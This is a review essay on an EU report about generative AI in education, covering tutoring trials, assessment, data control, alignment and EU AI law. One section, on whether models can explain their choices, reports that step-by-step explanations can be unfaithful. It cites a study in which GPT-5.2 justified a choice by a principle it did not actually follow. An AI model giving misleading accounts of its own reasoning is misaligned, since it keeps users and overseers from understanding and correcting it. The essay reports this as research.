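Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested this directly with 211 undergraduates. Each had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers allowed some students to use AI, which about 70% of them did, and forbade it for the rest. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later,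 the group that had been allowed AI still led by 3.9 points and also wrote better essays without it.

How students used the AI seems to have mattered. In the chat logs, 61% of users worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it write for them, and most of the rest did both. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This part of the evidence is thin, because the 9% is only a handful of people and students chose how to use the AI.

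The result supports the report's view of writing, with one large reservation. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, so students who saved effort on drafting could put it into reading, but students working at home could put it into something else.

### Marking, homework and exams

The report argues in its discussion of method that homework may change so much that marking software becomes pointless. Tuomi and colleagues also warn that, even if homework stays as it is, automation may cut the teacher out of the "learning loop", because good teaching requires the teacher to keep learning too. Marking is tedious, but teachers learn from it. A teacher marking thirty sets of fraction problems might find that nine pupils wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, see that they are adding the tops and the bottoms, and know what to cover in the next lesson. The teacher might also notice that one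 pupil's work is neat for half a page and then gets much worse. If software returns only the marks, the teacher saves an evening but loses this information.

Software can list common errors, probably faster than a tired teacher, and that would be enough for the nine pupils. It would help less with the pupil whose work got much worse, because software reports only what its designers thought to record, and the authors say teachers also learn about pupils' emotions and attitudes from homework.

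The trials show ways to keep the teacher involved. In Harrison and colleagues' trial, AI marked the tests and the class teacher then checked and approved the marks, which gives up some of the time saved. In the Google and Eedi trial, tutors accepted 76.4% of the AI's messages almost unchanged. They stepped in most often because a student was losing patience with the AI's questions. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new teaching practices from the drafts. So automation does not have to stop teachers learning, but these tutors were experts who read every message, and a school buying software to save time may not want to pay for that.

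The forecast that AI will change homework also has some support. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo et al., 2025) describes a trial in four high-school classes in which some students had GPT-4 sessions instead of ordinary homework. These students were more satisfied and learned at least as much as the others, and one group learned significantly more.

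Tuomi and colleagues expect a broader shift from summative assessment, which certifies or ranks results, to formative assessment, which gives feedback to improve learning. Formative assessment used to be expensive because a teacher had to fit it to each student. Software that follows students' work can give continuous feedback and might make some "stop-and-test" exams unnecessary. AI has also made the take-home essay less trustworthy. In an anonymous poll at Stanford in January 2023, almost a fifth of students said they had used ChatGPT in their final exams.

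The Turkish trial is a serious problem for this forecast. A system that continuously assessed those students' practice would have reported excellent progress, with grades up by 48% or 127%. Only a stop-and-test exam without AI showed that one group had fallen behind and the other had gained nothing. Better formative assessment might have caught the problem by looking at how students got their answers. Chung and colleagues' system did something similar by distinguishing a student who types "Please tell me the answer" from one who asks what a variable represents. But they too relied on a supervised written exam to find out whether anyone had learned more. AI may well lead to more frequent feedback, but its use also seems to make occasional exams without it more important.

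Tuomi and colleagues had stronger reasons to expect rapid progress in automated essay scoring. Developers can train a language model on people's ratings of essays for persuasiveness or use of evidence. Tuomi and colleagues add in a footnote that developers can also use such a scorer to train chatbots to write better essays. That would make a high score even weaker evidence of what a student can do.

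### Can a language model explain its choices?

Tuomi and colleagues say that a person and a machine can share agency only if each can follow the other's reasoning. They were surprised to find that language models seemed to allow this. In their example, they showed GPT-3.5 a worked answer to a puzzle about a coin that starts heads up and is flipped twice, then gave it a similar case. It replied that two is an even number, so the coin was still heads up. They conclude that language models "can do what humans do" and explain what they are doing and why, although the models may get facts wrong.

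The example shows that the model could write out sensible steps, but not that those steps produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning in general can persuade readers without reflecting how the model reached its decision. The report's warning about factual errors does not cover this risk, because an explanation can get every fact about the coin right and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

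Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to test models' explanations of their own judgements. A model makes a yes-or-no judgement, for instance that a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors.

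The explanations are informative, but between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. For leading models, the rate was about 7%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

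Researchers still disagree about whether models have any special insight into themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, and took this as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did, so this test gave no evidence of special insight. The two studies used methods too different for either result to refute the other.

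Neither study involved tutoring, so the 7% may not carry over to classrooms. But a pupil who asks a chatbot why it set a certain exercise would struggle to notice a misleading reply. With an explicit learner model, she can see the actual reason, which is that one wrong answer lowered the estimate to 20%. This is a good argument for letting a chatbot handle the conversation while a separate, open model chooses the tasks. Tuomi and colleagues expected developers to combine generative AI with older knowledge-based systems, though mainly because of the limitations of language models.

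## Control of AI and learning data, and advice for EU policy

In their pages on data and the AI industry, Tuomi and colleagues ask who will control the models that schools use and the records of how pupils learn. For example, whether a pupil can see a tutoring system's estimate of her depends on who makes the system and what the maker lets schools change.

### Possible paths for the AI industry

The authors thought a few very large firms might come to dominate AI. They also thought progress might hit a technical barrier, such as a shortage of energy or computing power, which would let smaller developers catch up. Or developers might share open models that many others could build on.

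Tuomi and colleagues considered dominance by a few firms likely unless the industry hit such a barrier. They based this on a model of industrial innovation by William Abernathy and James Utterback. In a young industry, firms try many designs because nobody knows which will sell. Early carmakers, for example, offered steam, electric and petrol cars. Once one design becomes dominant, firms compete mainly on making it better and more cheaply. That favours firms that can afford large investments, and many of the others leave. Tuomi and colleagues suggest that generative AI may already have its dominant design in the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models.

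But a dominant design does not need an owner. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and anyone with enough computers can build one. If a few firms control AI, the cause is more likely to be the cost of training, and the report's figures on cost point in both directions:

- Anthropic told investors it would need up to $5 billion to compete. It also argued that the companies with the best models in 2025–26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.
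- A large group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open model, on 384 processors for three and a half months. At more than €15,000 each, the processors alone would cost about €5.8 million to buy.
- University researchers made the chatbot Vicuna for about $300 by training Meta's LLaMA model further on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. With GPT-4 as the judge, it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

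The authors point out that the $300 does not include what Meta spent on LLaMA. They also cite research which found that such cheap derivatives have limits that only larger models overcome. Vicuna is good evidence that adapting a model is cheap once somebody else has paid to train it, but not that a university or a ministry could match the leading firms.

Anthropic's forecast looks about half right in December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, but the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are only some months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, releases its Kimi models this way, and they have ranked among the strongest open models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is wider than the public one. A few firms lead and others have kept following them, a mixture of the paths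 in the report.

The authors also expected the core of shared models to develop more slowly. They compared these models with Linux, the open-source operating system, where a small group tightly controls the core because so much other software depends on it. This comparison has not held up well so far. One language model can often replace another with little rebuilding, since both take in and return text, and open-weight models have continued to improve quickly.

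### Why governments that run schools should care

If schools use a closed model over the internet, a company decides which topics are off limits, what the model costs and when an old version disappears, even if a ministry writes the curriculum. With an open-weight model, the ministry could test one version and keep it for the whole school year. It could also run the model on its own servers, so that pupils' messages stayed there. The ministry would need skilled staff and computers for this, and the model would still reflect the original developer's choices about training.

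Tuomi and colleagues ask whether governments should help pay for developing foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. They cite estimates of $2–5 million for training GPT-3.5 and $8 million for Google's PaLM, which are tiny compared with the cost of education. They acknowledge that these estimates cover little more than the computing for one training run. Anthropic planned to spend more than 600 times the PaLM figure, so comparing these estimates with the cost of education makes a competitive model look much more affordable than it was.

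The case for public funding is stronger for smaller languages, because commercial developers have less reason to serve them. Researchers at the University of Turku trained an open Finnish model on a European supercomputer, but they told a reporter they were starting to run out of Finnish text, a shortage that more money would not easily fix.

### Who holds data about learning

Learning data are records of how people learn on digital platforms, rather than their grades and certificates. When a pupil works on fractions, a platform can record each attempt, how long she took and whether she asked for a hint. Until recently, researchers could collect such detail only in small studies. According to Tuomi and colleagues, large global platforms and isolated research projects now hold most of these data. They think the platforms probably have more data about students than teachers, schools or policymakers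 do.

In *Regulating artificial intelligence in the education domain*, a 2024 brief for the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), Tuomi gives the example of Carnegie Learning, a company that said its new mathematics tutor drew on the experience of 5.5 million students and more than 1.2 billion problems. A university or a new firm would struggle to assemble similar data. Tuomi considers access to such data an important part of a shift in power from local policymakers to technology providers.

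Privacy law can stop a company from misusing a pupil's records, but it does not give researchers or ministries a way to learn from them. The report therefore treats data as a matter of industrial policy too, with European data spaces as a remedy. A data space is a set of shared rules, formats and technical connections that lets organisations use one another's data without putting it all in a central database.

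Suppose schools in three countries use three mathematics platforms. Each company can study only its own pupils, and each ministry sees mostly exam results. In a data space for learning, the companies would record pupils' attempts in a common format, and agreed rules would determine who could ask which questions. A researcher could then ask whether pupils learn more when a hint comes after the first mistake or after the third. Each company could run the calculation on its own records and return only the totals.

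In a similar method called federated learning, AI developers send a model to each place where data are stored, train it there and collect only the changes to its parameters. Tuomi and colleagues think this could meet many requirements of European data-protection law, but the changes can sometimes reveal something about the records used to train the model.

In 2023, Europe had no data space for learning. An EU project was designing one for skills data, which mostly record what people can do rather than how they learned it. The association Prometheus-X was in the early stages of developing ways for education bodies to pool data, including for training AI.

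Someone would also have to decide what to record. Existing formats can log a pupil's activity, but the authors say that knowledge about learning should guide what they record. For the pupil who worked out 5/6 and typed 5/5, a simple log would contain a wrong answer and a time, while a better one might include her explanation that she had mistyped. The authors call data structures "inherently political" because choices like this depend on what people think education is for.

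A data space cannot do much if the big platforms stay out of it. Tuomi hoped in 2024 that the EU's Data Act might return power over data to users. That seems optimistic for education, because the Act's main right of access covers data from connected devices, not from ordinary learning websites.

### A pause on data about social and emotional skills

Tuomi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence, 21st century competences, and socio-emotional learning in education*, proposed a moratorium on using data about "non-epistemic competence components" in machine learning systems until people better understand the effects on society. These are the parts of competence other than knowledge, and they include soft, social and emotional skills. He argued that using AI to model and measure them could cause major social problems.

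The 2023 report mentions this proposal and helps to explain the worry. Many skills like empathy and leadership are linked to personality, and simple teaching methods often can't change them, even though collecting data on them looks to an engineer much like collecting data on algebra. Some European countries also place pupils on different educational paths based on what they are expected to achieve. A pupil who scores low in fractions can practise them, but a quiet pupil who scores low for leadership may have nothing to correct, and the score could still affect which path she is placed on.

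The moratorium would have drawbacks. Tuomi and colleagues also hope that AI will support neurodiverse students, much as spell-checkers help students with dyslexia, but software that helps an autistic pupil follow a group discussion might need the data that the moratorium would exclude. People would also probably struggle to understand the effects of such systems if nobody tried them, so a workable moratorium would probably need exceptions for small, closely supervised studies.

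The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's main AI law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions among the practices the law bans. The ban took effect in February 2025 and applies to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It makes a camera that rates pupils' boredom illegal, but it does not cover software that grades teamwork from typed messages. In that respect the ban is much narrower than Tuomi's moratorium, though it is firmer because it has no planned end and carries fines.

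### Whose values should a school's AI follow?

Developers call the work of making an AI system behave acceptably "alignment". In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. In 2023 Anthropic used another model for much of the judging, guided by a "constitution" of 16 principles. Someone still has to choose the judges or the principles. Tuomi and colleagues conclude that alignment in practice means "alignment with developer and evaluator preferences".

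Those preferences may not suit a school. If a pupil asks for the solution to an exercise, most evaluators would presumably like a correct, polite and complete answer, but her teacher would rather the chatbot gave a hint. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial helped students through their exercises and did nothing harmful in the usual sense, yet those students later did worse without it.

The authors therefore want alignment in schools to rest on an explicit ethics of education. They suggest, for example, that developers could test models against the Commission's 2022 ethical guidelines for teachers. This is practical, but such a test would cover only what a model writes, and trials would still be needed to find out how the model affects pupils.

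It would also be hard to agree on the ethics. The paper recognises that people interpret ethical principles in incompatible ways, and says that any technical definition of alignment will need a theory of how individual values lead to collective choices, but it doesn't offer one. Tuomi goes further in the 2024 brief, where he would judge a system by whether it develops human agency, whether it does so fairly, and whether the people affected have an accepted process for making the trade-offs. He proposes an "agency development impact assessment" alongside the assessment of fundamental rights that EU law already includes.

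Tuomi rejects "do no harm" as a basis for regulation because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an innovation. His own proposal has the same problem, since long-term effects on agency are at least as hard to predict. He answers that regulators should learn as they go, with a public registry of problems and solutions and better training for teachers. That would help with faults that appear quickly, but Tuomi concedes that many concerns in education are not "incidents", because they develop slowly across a whole society.

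### Action and research in the six conclusions

The final chapter has six headings. The last, "the new trivium", refers to grammar, logic and rhetoric, the first part of a medieval education. Tuomi and colleagues think generative AI requires rethinking core skills such as writing and mathematics, but they do not say which skills would form the new trivium. The table separates what they want governments to do from what they want researchers or policymakers to study.

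| Conclusion | Requests for action | Requests for research or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Next internet | None | Develop educational uses and study the effects of sensing networks and decentralised identifiers |
| Data | Treat learning as strategically important in European data spaces; monitor digital education; protect children's rights | Weigh the opportunities of learning data against the risks |
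| Human-AI interaction | Regulate the design of learning tools to protect children's safety, security, privacy and ownership | Reinterpret theories of shared agency to include AI |
| Skills | None | Ask whether curricula need a broader idea of competence and whether to redefine digital skills |
| Assessment | Adopt common standards for micro-credentials | Study how generative AI affects assessment and skills such as critical thinking |
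| New trivium | None | Work out detailed classroom uses of generative AI and what they imply for policy |

The requests for action are mild. The authors write that data spaces "could play a key role" if they included learning, but don't say who should pay or which platforms should take part. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, had already recommended common standards for micro-credentials in 2022. The authors also call for regulation of learning tools and name the interests to protect, but they propose no rule.

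The chapter does not work out the practical consequences of the questions about skills. The EU wants 80% of adults to have basic digital skills. If officials redefine those skills because of AI, they will need either a new target or two sets of figures to tell whether adults have improved.

The executive summary is stricter in places. It says that AI "must be trustworthy before it is fully embedded into the curriculum", and that anyone introducing new technology in schools must understand where students' personal data go. A ministry could make both requirements conditions for buying software. The six conclusions include neither these requirements nor the moratorium.

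### EU law and policy in December 2026

When the report came out, the AI Act was still a proposal. It became law in 2024 and classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding who gets a place, assessing what students have learned and watching for cheating in exams. The report had said that online exam monitoring would benefit from EU-level policy, and the Act provides some.

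The high-risk category also includes systems that assess learning in order to steer it. An AI tutor that chooses exercises based on its estimate of what the pupil knows would therefore probably count as high-risk when a school uses it. Its provider would have to manage the risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it.

The high-risk rules that provide these protections in education will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

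One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. Until the new date, a school can buy exam-scoring software whose maker has not met the high-risk duties, although data-protection law and the ban on emotion recognition still apply.

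The omnibus also loosened the Act's rule on AI literacy. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), by the learning platform AI Campus, organisations that provide or use AI systems must still help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. The rule covers people who work for an organisation or act on its behalf, so it does not require schools to teach pupils about AI.

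The Commission set out its plans for pupils in an education package announced on 5 November 2026. It intends to pilot an AI Literacy Certificate from the 2027/28 school year, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). A proposed Healthy Screens Pledge would offer guidance on screen time and online safety, and a proposed EU Teachers Agenda stresses teachers' agency in deciding how schools use AI.

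That emphasis on agency resembles the report's, but this does not show that the report influenced it. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the report, and agency is a common idea in education. Tuomi's 2024 brief cites the report, but that is a self-citation.

Tuomi and colleagues expected subject knowledge to matter less as AI made it easy to find, but the Commission's package is now trying to reverse a decline in reading, mathematics and science. In the 2025 PISA tests, 33.9% of the EU's 15-year-olds underachieved in mathematics and 31.3% in reading. These aims can fit together, since a pupil who reads badly will struggle to check a chatbot's answers, but they compete for time in the school day.

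The European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) summarises a paper which found that generative AI can improve students' performance without improving their learning, and that educational tools generally produce better results than general-purpose ones. These findings agree with the tutoring trials. Four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education in 2025, before the main rules on AI in education applied.

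The plans for schools remain voluntary. On 19 November 2026, ministers approved conclusions calling for people of all ages to have the skills to use AI critically and responsibly, as described in the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026). The November package includes two proposed Council recommendations, on basic skills and on teachers. The Council has yet to adopt them, and such recommendations are not binding, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026) notes. In its *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026), dated 24 November, the European Commission repeated that member states are responsible for what schools teach. The Commission can design an AI certificate, but national and regional authorities will decide whether to include it in the curriculum.
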